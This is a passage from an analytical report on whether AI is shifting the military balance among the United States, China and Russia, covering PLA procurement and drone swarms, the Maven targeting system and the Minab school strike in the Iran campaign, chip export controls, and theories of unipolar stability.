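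The PLA published such sensitive requests partly to reach civilian companies, because the state-owned defence giants have struggled with AI. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, an earlier CSET study by McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), found that the PLA's range of AI suppliers had widened. But many of the requests are open only to companies that have been in business for at least three years, which shuts out new ones. The PLA does make exceptions, as some units asked for models from DeepSeek, an AI company founded in 2023.

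### One soldier and 200 drones

In January 2026 Chinese state television showed a test by the PLA's National University of Defence Technology in which one soldier controlled a swarm of more than 200 fixed-wing drones launched from several vehicles, according to NDTV's *Chinese Army Showcases 200-Drone Swarm Controlled By Single Operator*. Because one person cannot steer 200 aircraft at once, the drones divide the work among themselves. Some search, some jam or act as decoys, and others attack. Each drone carries its own software and exchanges data with the rest. The researchers trained the swarm in simulators and in real flights. One of them, Xiang Xiaojia, said they had also tested it under jamming, and that a drone could then plan its own route and continue the search.

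If this works in war, the PLA will not need a pilot for each drone. But NDTV reported no hit rates or losses, and no test range can reproduce an enemy that shoots back and changes its methods every few weeks.

China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a Chinese state-owned maker of military electronics, warned in September 2026 that hundreds of drones flying together may look impressive without being effective in combat. Its criteria for a real capability include whether the swarm survives, understands its surroundings and plans well, according to Liang (2026), *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*. CETC also said that China was moving from isolated experiments towards large-scale use. In March, state television had shown a complete swarm system called Atlas, with launch, command and support vehicles.

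Chen Yi-fan of Tamkang University in Taiwan told Military Times that China's military, the PLA, had overtaken the US military in drone swarms, citing the drone carriers the PLA already has in service. The claim is plausible for the number of drones, since China has the factories to build them. Neither country has had the chance to find out whether Chinese swarms would fight better than American ones.

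### How far behind Chinese writers think they are

*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* covers 140 Chinese articles on military AI from 1988 to 2022. Hardly anyone in China wrote about the subject before 2015. Interest grew quickly after the United States announced its third offset, a programme to restore military superiority, in late 2014, and after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Wang Li, an employee of CETC, wrote in 2017 that the United States meant to widen its lead through the third offset and that China "urgently needs to catch up". The third offset thus helped persuade Chinese strategists that they had to compete in AI. In July 2017 the Chinese government published a national AI plan that some foreign analysts think closely resembles two White House reports from 2016.

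Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defence University wrote in 2016 that falling behind in AI worried him more than earlier gaps. An army can catch up in vehicles by buying newer ones, he wrote, and in networks by investing for long enough, but an army that fell behind in AI might never catch up, because "war may not give you time". Writers in 2021 still described China's development of military AI as "relatively lagging behind".

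Bresnick found the same worry in articles published between 2020 and 2022. He read 130 and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles. Most of their authors worked for the PLA, the defence industry or universities, and most thought the United States was ahead in military AI. Researchers at Tsinghua University, one of China's best, wrote that military AI in China was "still in its infancy" compared with other military powers.

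Bresnick thinks this last judgement may be exaggerated. An engineer at CETC has an incentive to overstate the problems, because his company sells solutions to them. But Chinese authors take a professional risk when they criticise the PLA, and censors may remove the harshest criticism. Many of the writers would not have known about secret projects, and the articles predate the wide use of large language models.

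Sophie Wushuang Yi, a researcher at Tsinghua, told Military Times in 2026 that Chinese academics openly acknowledged in their writing that the country "cannot currently close the overall gap" with the United States in military AI. But American officials warn that China is about to overtake them. Both sides can be sincere, since each knows its own failures best and mainly sees the other's announcements.

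A few Chinese authors have questioned the rush to adopt AI. Li Hao and Du Yanbo wrote in 2022 that reforming the PLA around a vague idea of what AI could do might lead to "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder". But nearly all of the 140 articles urge China to move faster.

### Too little data and too few chips

Software learns to recognise a ship or an ambush from examples, and the PLA has few examples from real combat. Many of the writers Bresnick studied consider this a serious handicap, because the PLA's exercises are less intense than war and a system trained on them may fail in battle. Writers at the Dalian Naval Academy complained that some units still kept records on paper, which other units could not use. Branches of the armed forces also collect data in different formats and do not share it well. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize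 AI* lists other missing data that the CSET researchers identified, including classified images of foreign weapons and the electronic signatures of their radars.

Chinese writers have suggested several remedies: simulating battles, using methods that learn from small samples, and getting help from companies that are good at processing data. Each has drawbacks. Simulated data, for instance, reflects its designers' assumptions about how the enemy will behave, which may prove wrong in a war.

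The US advantage in operational data may also be smaller than it appears. Yi contrasts the PLA with a US military that has collected such data through decades of wars abroad. Most of it comes from Iraq and Afghanistan, where the enemy had no navy and hardly any radar. It would be of little use for training a model to find a Chinese destroyer that is jamming US sensors. Data from the 2026 war with Iran is more useful, because US forces faced large numbers of missiles and drones.

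Poor sensors also hold China back. The vice chairman of a Chinese sensor industry association wrote that China makes many kinds of sensor, but their quality is well below that of the best foreign ones. Others found underwater sensors inadequate, a problem that better software alone cannot fix. Some authors proposed making up for low quality with very large numbers, which is realistic given China's manufacturing capacity. They also complained that drones and ships could not send data back fast enough for real-time processing, and that units developed equipment without common standards.

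Advanced chips are scarce in China because the United States has restricted their sale there since October 2022. The CSET researchers found PLA requests for chips designed by the US companies Nvidia and AMD, and for DeepSeek models trained on US hardware. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick use such evidence to argue for tighter limits. The requests suggest that PLA units prefer American chips to the ones available at home. The requests for DeepSeek models also show how easily restricted chips can help the PLA indirectly, since any unit can download the models DeepSeek publishes.

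A shortage of chips would affect some projects more than others. Training and running large models for a whole headquarters takes a great deal of compute, far more than a drone needs to recognise a truck or a program needs to sort sonar recordings. The chip controls therefore probably slow China's decision-support systems more than its missiles and drones, which most directly threaten US forces near Taiwan.

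### Who gives the orders

The PLA's leaders want AI partly because they do not trust their own officers. According to the CSET researchers, they fear that the chain of command would be overwhelmed in a fast war, and they hope that decision-support systems can compensate for its inexperience. Official doctrine nevertheless holds that a machine can only assist. In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) searched more than 145,000 articles from PLA Daily, the armed forces' official newspaper, for statements that final authority belongs to a human commander. He found 45 in 2018 and 153 in 2025, a 3.4-fold increase. The number of articles on AI rose 2.6-fold over the same period, from 967 to 2,513.

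The stated reason for the doctrine is that only a human can bear the risk and responsibility of war. Lim counted phrases by keyword, so his figures measure how often the newspaper repeats the doctrine, not whether officers believe it.

China has removed many of its most experienced commanders. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the senior general on the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff. Five of the six members whom Xi appointed to the commission in 2022 are now gone, leaving only Xi and Zhang Shengmin. Zhang Shengmin has spent his career in party discipline and has never commanded troops in the field. The International Institute for Strategic Studies, a research centre in London, judged in February that the purges had harmed readiness and left serious gaps in command, according to The Straits Times' *China's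 Xi urges deeper anti-graft fight in military, Xinhua reports*.

Lim thinks Xi's distrust of his army's commanders explains both the purges and the enthusiasm for AI. In Lim's view, Xi can tolerate an empty commission because he expects machines to do some of its work. The timing fits this argument, but corruption and Xi's wish for loyalty can also explain the purges. The procurement requests do not settle the question, because most are for small trials and none shows that a machine has taken over a general's job.

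On 30 July 2026, at a study session of the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, Xi called for wider military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and for the PLA to "gradually establish an intelligent military system", according to Xinhua's *Xi Focus* (2026). He also demanded the party's "absolute leadership" over the armed forces, more political loyalty and a continued fight against corruption. He set the PLA's centenary in 2027 as the date for its current goals. The word "gradually" suggests that he does not expect the intelligent system to be ready by then.

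The party's absolute leadership of the PLA is hard to combine with fast, scattered fighting. Drone crews in Ukraine often have minutes to act on what they see. Writers in PLA Daily have admitted that drone warfare is too fast for China's chain of command, and have pointed to Delta, the Ukrainian software that shows units a shared picture of the battlefield. American analysts doubt that the party will let junior officers decide for themselves, according to DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026). Yi also sees an unresolved conflict between the PLA's centralised habits and the decentralised decisions that AI-enabled operations require. Bresnick told Military Times that the government also fears AI might produce information that contradicts the party's ideas.

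AI could make this problem smaller or larger. A swarm that carries out a task set by headquarters needs few junior officers, which suits a leadership that does not trust them. But if US forces cut the link between headquarters and the swarm, an officer used to waiting for permission would have to manage the software alone, though he has never been allowed to overrule it.

### Russia's cheap and narrow route

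Soviet generals were among the first to understand how networks and guided weapons would change war. After the US Assault Breaker tests of 1982, they wrote of "reconnaissance-strike complexes", their name for battle networks, and concluded that a military-technical revolution had begun. CNAS quotes the historian Norman Friedman as writing that they had come to regard the Americans as "scientific magicians". Soviet industry could not supply the computers and sensors for an equivalent, and Russia still lacks much of the electronics its doctrine calls for.

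Russia's official statements about AI are ambitious. President Vladimir Putin told students in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Russia's 2014 military doctrine had already listed drones, robotic weapons and automated command networks as features of modern war. In 2022 the defence ministry presented its policy on AI weapons at United Nations talks in Geneva. The policy keeps people responsible for the use of these weapons, but Russia insists that each state should decide what form human control takes. It opposes a treaty to ban or limit autonomous weapons, and has argued that greater autonomy can make weapons more accurate. Like Chinese doctrine, the policy leaves human commanders formally in charge, but Russia has been able to learn in war how much control its units want to keep.

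The war in Ukraine has favoured simple weapons that factories can make in large numbers. Putin said in April 2025 that Russian forces had received more than 1.5 million drones in the previous year. Most were small and steered by a pilot. The best known of the larger ones is the Geran, a Russian-built version of Iran's Shahed.

Russia has used AI to find and hit targets. Videos from late 2023 showed the Lancet, a Russian attack drone, apparently locking on to vehicles, though analysts could not tell how reliably it did so. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency described another drone, the V2U, that Russian forces were using in the Sumy region. According to the agency, the V2U can search for and choose targets by itself, which would make it a fully autonomous weapon. The agency also said that it navigates by camera, as some Ukrainian drones do. Ukraine had the wreckage to examine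 but also a motive to warn its allies, and the agency gave little information about how often the V2U picks the right target.

The same wreckage showed Russia's greatest weakness, its dependence on foreign chips. The V2U's computer was a Chinese board built around a Jetson, a small Nvidia module sold for robots and cameras. Ukrainian officials reported a similar module in a Geran that month. Russian factories can only make chips that are several generations older. Western states have banned sales of these modules to Russia since 2022, so Russia buys them through intermediaries, many of them in China and Hong Kong. The bans raise prices and cause delays, but a module the size of a bank card is easy to smuggle, and Russia needs only one per drone.

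It would be much harder to smuggle the many thousands of large chips that a leading AI company uses to train a model. Russia's main developers, the bank Sberbank and the internet company Yandex, are far behind the American and Chinese leaders. The Russian army can still download foreign open-weight models, but its opponents have them too, and it would depend on foreigners to publish better ones.

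Russia has reorganised its forces faster than it has improved its electronics. In August 2024 the defence ministry set up a drone centre called Rubicon, which tests new equipment and tactics and sends its own units to the front. These units hunt Ukrainian drone crews and the vehicles that supply them, since a trained crew is harder to replace than a drone. They helped cut the Ukrainian supply road into Russia's Kursk region in early 2025. In November 2025 a Russian officer announced that Russia had formed the Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch of the armed forces like the one Ukraine created in 2024. The PLA is still discussing this kind of organisational change.

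Russia's experience is limited, however, because it comes from a largely static front against an opponent with few modern aircraft and no large navy. Russia has learned how to make ground too dangerous to cross, but much less about fighting a war in which US aircraft and long-range missiles attack its drone factories, depots and headquarters from the first night. It has had the most practice with cheap drones, but it is vulnerable to them too, and drone boats have badly damaged its own fleet.

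### Which US strengths each could offset

China has the best chance against US ships and airfields in the western Pacific. It already has the missiles, and AI would mainly help with the hard task of finding a moving ship and tracking it until a missile arrives. This takes narrow software, many sensors and a network that survives attack. China can build the software and sensors, but it is uncertain whether it can build the network. Even partial success could force US carriers to stay further away, which would leave their aircraft less time over Taiwan on each flight.

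China can also jam US satellites and communications, and it has shown that it can destroy a satellite. A war without satellites would hurt the United States more if it were fighting across an ocean, but China would also lose much of its ability to aim at distant ships.

US submarines look much safer. China's procurement requests show that it is eager to find them, but Chinese experts consider their country's underwater sensors too weak, and seawater absorbs most of the signal before any algorithm can process it. China would also find it hard to make up for the decades of practice the US has in running large operations. Decision-support software may help Chinese staff officers prepare a plan faster, but it cannot identify which generals would cope if the plan failed, and Xi has dismissed the ones with experience of war.

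Russia could offset less of the US advantage than China could, and closer to its own territory. Very large numbers of cheap drones would make it dangerous for US and allied troops to mass near a front in eastern Europe, and would use up air defence missiles that NATO cannot quickly replace. Russia could also jam satellite navigation over the battlefield, as it does in Ukraine. But it has no good way to counter US stealth aircraft or US surveillance of whole regions from space, and its use of AI so far does not provide one. If Russia neutralised part of the US advantage in Europe, it would probably be more because of its factories, jammers and four years of practice in Ukraine than because of AI.

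Neither China nor Russia is close to being able to stop the United States from moving large forces across the world and keeping them supplied. The United States depends on tankers, transport ships, bases and allies to do this. AI could help an enemy find and hit some of these, especially the bases, but China and Russia would have to build a similar support network of their own before they could fight a major war far from their borders.

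## Whether AI is strengthening the US lead instead

The objection that AI widens the US lead rests on the fact that software can only propose strikes on what sensors detect and weapons can reach. The best evidence for it comes from the 2026 air campaign against Iran, in which US forces used AI to choose targets on a larger scale than they ever had before.

### How the Maven Smart System works

The main software in that campaign was the Maven Smart System, which the US data-analysis company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 because its drones were filming far more than its analysts could watch. An executive of the satellite company Maxar once estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's images. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* and Klare (2026), in *AI Plays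 Major Role in the War on Iran*, describe how the system turns such material into strikes:

1. It gathers data from satellites, drones, radar and intercepted communications and puts everything on one map. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, had connected 179 sources by 2024.
2. Image-recognition models scan the pictures and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. An analyst confirms or rejects the label.
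3. When the analyst selects a target, the software lists the forces that could strike it and ranks them by distance, fuel and time to strike.
4. An officer picks one and orders the strike from the same screen.
5. Sensors record the result. The system then goes through the damage reports and can produce a new target list within minutes.

Staff used to do this work across eight or nine systems, often copying data between them by hand. Drew Cukor, the marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said analysts spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent thinking about it. Since late 2024 the system has also included Claude, Anthropic's language model. A planner can ask for all known radar stations in order of importance, or for patterns in thousands of earlier detections.

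The savings in staff may matter more than the speed. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used about 20 people to match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That cell, which many consider the most efficient in US history, had more than 2,000 people.

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. CSIS calls this ten times what was possible before Maven, but does not give the earlier figure. Over the first 38 days, US forces carried out about 13,000 strikes, or about 340 a day. The first day was about three times as busy as the average, partly because planners can list fixed sites before a war starts. The 38-day average is probably a better guide to how fast the system handles new targets.

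### The school in Minab

One of the first day's targets was an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit it and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. Other counts go as high as 175. The Pentagon has not released its investigation, but officials described it to Bloomberg in September.

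The Minab school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. By 2017 walls separated it from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and playground markings. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system with no link to the main targeting database (The New Indian Express, *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, 2026). The targeting database still listed the site as military when the Trump administration ordered an overwhelming opening assault, which left little time for checking.

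The Pentagon had also cut the staff whose job was to protect civilians. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, officials said some Central Command personnel relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that nothing shows its software was at fault. The company has since built tools that recheck old intelligence. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

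People made the original mistake, and nobody has shown that software picked the school by itself. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported this in March. The US military has also made such errors without Maven. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, cites a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 strike there that killed ten civilians. But the September account adds, as the early reports did not, that some officers seem to have treated the software as a safeguard, although it relied on the same faulty database they did.

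Speed increases the harm from such errors. If one target file in 200 is wrong, a force that strikes 100 targets a day hits a wrong one every two days on average, and one that strikes 1,000 hits five a day. The true error rate in Iran is unknown. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data from 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and that Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. CSIS reports that the system has since improved dramatically, but gives no newer accuracy rate.

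### What a strike rate shows about winning

There are real signs of a US lead. The campaign shows that US forces can now find, choose and hit targets very quickly with few staff. No other military has done this on the same scale, and China's comparable projects mostly seem to be small trials.

But the number of strikes measures effort rather than success. The White House said the targets hit included more than 2,000 command sites, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones, yet Iran's government survived and the United States did not achieve its objectives. Software that can rank radar stations by importance cannot predict whether destroying them will make the other government give in.

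Faster targeting also uses up weapons faster. Suppose a force has 4,000 long-range missiles and fires one at each target. At 100 targets a day the stock lasts 40 days, and at 1,000 a day it lasts four. After that, the speed of the campaign depends on how fast factories can replace the missiles, or on whether aircraft can get close enough to drop cheaper bombs.

US aircraft could get that close in Iran because they controlled the sky. Drones could circle over their targets and send back video with little interference. Chinese forces would attack the communication links, satellites and headquarters on which Maven depends. The Iran campaign therefore provides good evidence of the US advantage over a weaker state, which few people doubted, but much less evidence about a war with China.

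### Who gains from which kind of technology

Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, offers a way to work out which countries a new military technology will help, based on how much money it takes to adopt, how much an armed force has to reorganise to use it, and whether commercial companies have their own reasons to develop it.

Expensive hardware favours rich states. Few countries can afford large aircraft carriers, for example, and the Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed. The need to reorganise can favour newcomers, because the leading military has the most people whose careers depend on the old way of fighting. This is another reason Britain fell behind with carriers. Its navy was the best in the world with battleships, so it saw aircraft mainly as spotters for the battleships' guns. The American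 and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and turned carriers into floating airfields.

Commercial demand spreads a technology quickly. Railways gave armies a new way to move troops, but merchants wanted them too, so every European power soon had them. Prussia still gained a temporary advantage by being the first to combine railways with rifles and the telegraph.

AI does not fit neatly into any of these patterns. Training an advanced model takes a great deal of costly hardware, but the finished model is software that is much cheaper to run and easy to copy. Companies develop most of it for civilian customers, so it should spread quickly. But a system that coordinates a whole battle has no obvious civilian equivalent, and a country that built a good one might keep its lead for years. Horowitz concluded in 2018 that it was too early to say which kind of AI would matter most. By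 2026 there is enough evidence to apply his questions to particular uses:

| Use of AI | Cost | Reorganisation needed | Speed of spread | Who is ahead in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the best general models | Very high | Little, as companies do the work | Months | United States, narrowly |
| Targeting software such as Maven | High, because it needs sensors, networks and weapons | Little | Slow | United States |
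| Cheap drones in large numbers | Low | A great deal | Fast | Ukraine and Russia in use, China in manufacturing |

Horowitz had already called Project Maven a "sustaining" technology, meaning one that improves what an organisation does without threatening anyone important in it. Maven's software sorts drone video, which doesn't lower the status of generals or fighter pilots. He contrasted it with the X-47B, an experimental drone that could land on a carrier by itself. The US Navy chose not to develop the X-47B into a combat aircraft and instead bought a tanker drone to refuel crewed fighters. Scharre explains that deck space is limited, so each combat drone would have displaced a fighter and its pilot.

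AI continues to strengthen the United States where it fits the existing force. Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS estimates that it now has roughly 80,000, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system. US forces have had much more trouble adopting cheap drones, which would change what soldiers and pilots do. Rivals have their best chance in areas like this, where AI does not fit the existing force.

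### How close China's models are

Scharre considers the United States and China to be at "essentially technological parity" in AI. He argues that Chinese models trail the best American ones by a few months and that adversarial distillation keeps them close. In adversarial distillation, a company sends a rival's model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers, gaining part of the benefit of the original training at a fraction of the cost. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all reported large attempts to do this to their models, in breach of their terms of service.

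Published measurements support him on the size of the gap. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models, many of which are Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average since January 2026. The Next Web (2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index, reports that the top American model led the top Chinese one by 2.7 per cent in March. That percentage means little, because it is based on a scale with no natural zero. The scale comes from Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and choose the better one. The models were 39 points apart, so users would prefer the American answer about 56 per cent of the time. But they were judging answers to everyday questions, and a model that does well on those may still be much worse at finding flaws in military software.

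*United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a larger estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which put the overall US lead at about 6.5 months. The institute calculated that the roughly sixteenfold US advantage in training compute should produce a lead of about 13 months, but that distillation cuts that lead roughly in half. A joint US-UK assessment also found that Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, performed significantly below the newest US models in cyber operations.

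Observers disagree about how much of China's progress comes from copying. Anthropic attributes that progress to distillation and to gaps in US export controls, but it competes with the Chinese developers and gains if Washington restricts them. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent, and that Chinese researchers have published real innovations. Better protection of US models could push the lead back towards 13 months if Anthropic is mostly right, but would change less if Chan is. Either way, copying alone can keep a follower close behind but gives it no obvious way to get ahead.

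### The gap in compute

The United States has a much larger lead in compute, the capacity to train and run models. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres in China. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026) put its capacity at 7 per cent of that of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee.

Huawei does not publish this number, so Epoch estimated it from satellite images. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, researchers counted and measured the cooling units to estimate how much heat they can remove, and therefore how much electricity the chips inside can use. They then estimated the number of chips from Huawei's sales and checked the power figure against the site's substation and backup generators. The result was equivalent to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects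 that this will reach 141,000 by early 2028, but Colossus 2 will grow as well.

Electricity is not holding Horinger back. The site uses about 170 megawatts, against 946 for Colossus 2 in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). That is 18 per cent of the power for 7 per cent of the computing, so Colossus 2 does about two and a half times as much computing per megawatt. Xataka cites almost the same ratio for the efficiency of Nvidia's newest chips compared with Huawei's.

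Comparing two sites can exaggerate the difference between two countries. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal puts the US share of the world's AI computing clusters, measured by performance, at about 75 per cent in May 2025 and China's at 15 per cent. That is a ratio of five to one, compared with fourteen to one between the two sites.

Some analysts expect the US lead to last. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that even if Huawei made a hundred times as many AI chips by 2027, it would not reach half of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI forecasts that Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to AI chips, will shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. Over the same period, however, Nvidia's lead in computing power per unit of memory will grow from about three times to nine. Multiplying the two 2028 leads implies that Huawei will produce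 roughly 1 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia that year.

The US could lose part of this lead by selling advanced chips to China. In January 2026 the Trump administration approved sales of Nvidia's H200, a more powerful chip than the H100, to China, though none had arrived by April. CFR estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

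Scharre does not dispute any of this. He compares compute today to factory capacity in the industrial age and wants tighter controls on chips. So he and those who see a commanding US lead mostly agree on the facts. They disagree about whether it matters more in war that the two sides have models of similar quality or that one side has far more machines to run them on.

For many military purposes, model quality probably matters more than the amount of compute. The PLA needs only a small part of China's computing capacity to run a targeting system, and the Communist Party could give the military priority over civilian users. Most American compute serves commercial customers rather than the Pentagon. The US lead in compute would matter more if armed forces used thousands of AI agents at once, for instance to search enemy networks for weaknesses, or if more compute let US companies improve their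 models faster than others could copy them.

### Renting the chips China cannot buy

US chip controls had a large gap. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips after the United States restricted sales to China. Data centres there supplied computing power to Chinese customers over the internet.

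A rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that took effect on 19 November 2026 aims to prevent companies from using "remote computing arrangements" to get round existing limits (BIS 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. They also need one for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Washington sees a high risk of smuggling.

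The threshold is low, at about 750 H100 chips according to a calculation repeated in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), or less than 1 per cent of the capacity at Horinger. The rule also covers chips already abroad, so a foreign data centre now needs permission to start serving a large Chinese customer with chips it already owns, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

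Data centres will have to find out who really owns their customers, and some have an incentive not to look closely. The rule also does nothing about chips already in China or distillation, which mainly requires access to a US model's answers. If the rule works, it will mainly slow the training of Chinese models.

### Getting new technology into use

If rivals can copy a model within months, the advantage goes to the military that first turns it into trained units, doctrine and supplies. Biddle found that opponents in land wars were on average less than three years apart in technology. If so, a technical lead cannot have been the main reason one side won most of those wars. He attributes victory to skill. Modern firepower destroys troops in the open, and armies survive it by using cover, spreading out, and combining infantry, tanks and artillery, which takes years of training.

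His finding is weaker evidence about AI than it may seem. An average can hide a few very unequal wars, and technology probably matters more in naval and air combat than in land combat. AI also changes faster than tanks. Epoch compares the recent four-month gap between open and closed models to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Being four months behind in AI could therefore matter more than being three years behind in tanks did, but only if the leader's forces use the newer model.

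The US record on drones shows how hard this is. In 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a programme to field thousands of low-cost autonomous systems quickly, but according to Scharre it produced only hundreds. The US had the technical knowledge, but its defence companies have spent decades building small numbers of very expensive weapons, and most cheap drone parts come from China, which the Pentagon does not want to depend on. American-made drones cost far more and often still contain Chinese components.

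The Pentagon now plans to spend over $1 billion on 340,000 drones by 2027, and the army wants at least a million by 2028. Ukraine already makes four times as many each year with an economy less than a hundredth the size of America's. US forces have caught up quickly before. In 2007 Defense Secretary Robert Gates made protection against roadside bombs a priority, and about 18 months later the military had fielded 10,000 new armoured vehicles. But large drone forces might threaten how the services see themselves, which the armoured vehicles did not. *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, a US Army War College study, warns that US plans assume technological superiority, and that enemies who adapt faster would leave US forces with "shrinking windows of superiority" in a long war.

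The US military has adopted AI office software much faster. The Pentagon has given three million military and civilian staff access to language models, and more than a million have used them, though this doesn't show that the models have changed how they work. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide its plan to link the sensors and weapons of all the services.

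The United States also depends on companies that can refuse to cooperate. While renegotiating a July 2025 contract, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "any lawful use" of Claude. Anthropic insisted on keeping terms that ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which obliges defence contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. President Trump also ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Claude was supporting operations in Iran during the dispute. Anthropic challenged the label in court, with mixed early results.

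Replacing it is slow because each model must be adapted to classified networks. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, admitted that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor". RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* describes the separation as a complex transfer of assets, staff and knowledge. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to supply models for classified work, but more than 1,000 employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their companies to refuse the Pentagon's demands.

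Segal thinks one of China's advantages is its more stable relationship between the party and companies. Chinese firms cannot easily refuse the state in public, though they may also be less willing to tell it that a system does not work. The Pentagon has recovered from a break with a company before. Google left Project Maven in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir soon took over. The latest dispute will probably delay the Pentagon by months rather than deprive it of the capability, but that is still a long delay when the US lead in models is only about four to seven months.

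## Whether superiority or parity makes war less likely

The United States has not fought a war with China or Russia since it became the dominant military power in 1991. It did not fight the Soviet Union during the Cold War either, and for much of that time neither country had a clear lead. Nuclear weapons may explain the peace in both periods, so the record since 1945 cannot by itself show whether superiority or parity makes war less likely. If US superiority has prevented war, losing it would be dangerous, whether through AI, cheap missiles or Chinese shipyards.

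### Why a dominant state might keep the peace

Political scientists call a world with one great power unipolar, a world with two bipolar and a world with several multipolar. *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (Wohlforth, 1999) argued that the unipolar world that followed the Cold War would be durable and peaceful. Wohlforth expected no other state to compete with the United States for leadership, because none could hope to beat it in a war or a long rivalry. Weaker states would also have less reason to fight each other, because everyone would know that the side with US backing would win. He thought the main danger was that the United States would stop getting involved abroad.

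Power transition theory also implies that war is less likely when one state is dominant. That state arranges alliances, borders and trade rules largely to suit itself. A rising state that dislikes these arrangements has to accept them while it is weak, but may fight to change them once it is nearly as strong. War is therefore most likely near parity, if the rising state is dissatisfied. The United States overtook Britain around 1900 without a war, partly because it had few quarrels with the world Britain had built. *The Balance of Power and War*, an online textbook chapter, concludes from the theory that a leading state should keep its lead and offer a rising one concessions in proportion to its growth.

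Balance-of-power theorists argue that rough military equality makes war less likely because it makes an attack unattractive to both sides. With no world government to protect states from each other, they expect a state that nobody can check to impose its will on the rest sooner or later. Mearsheimer, in *Back to the Future*, credited the absence of war in Europe after 1945 partly to the rough military equality of the United States and the Soviet Union.

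Famous wars do not settle whether superiority or parity makes war less likely. Kenneth Waltz points out in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* that many historians blame the First World War on two closely balanced coalitions, and many blame the Second on states that failed to unite against a stronger alliance.

### The wars a dominant state fights

Monteiro (2011), in *Unrest Assured*, accepted that great powers cannot fight each other when there is only one, but thought scholars had neglected other kinds of war. By his count, the United States was at war for 13 of the 22 years after the Cold War, in Kuwait, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. Those two decades made up less than 10 per cent of US history but more than 25 per cent of the country's time at war.

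He compared three periods in "great-power years", counting one for each great power in each calendar year. The bottom row of the table adds a simpler measure, the length of each period divided by its number of wars.

| | 1816–1945, several great powers | 1946–1989, two | 1990–2011, one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of great-power years at war | 18% | 16% | 59% |
| Wars involving a great power | 33 | 3 | 4 |
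| Average years per war | 4 | 15 | 5.5 |

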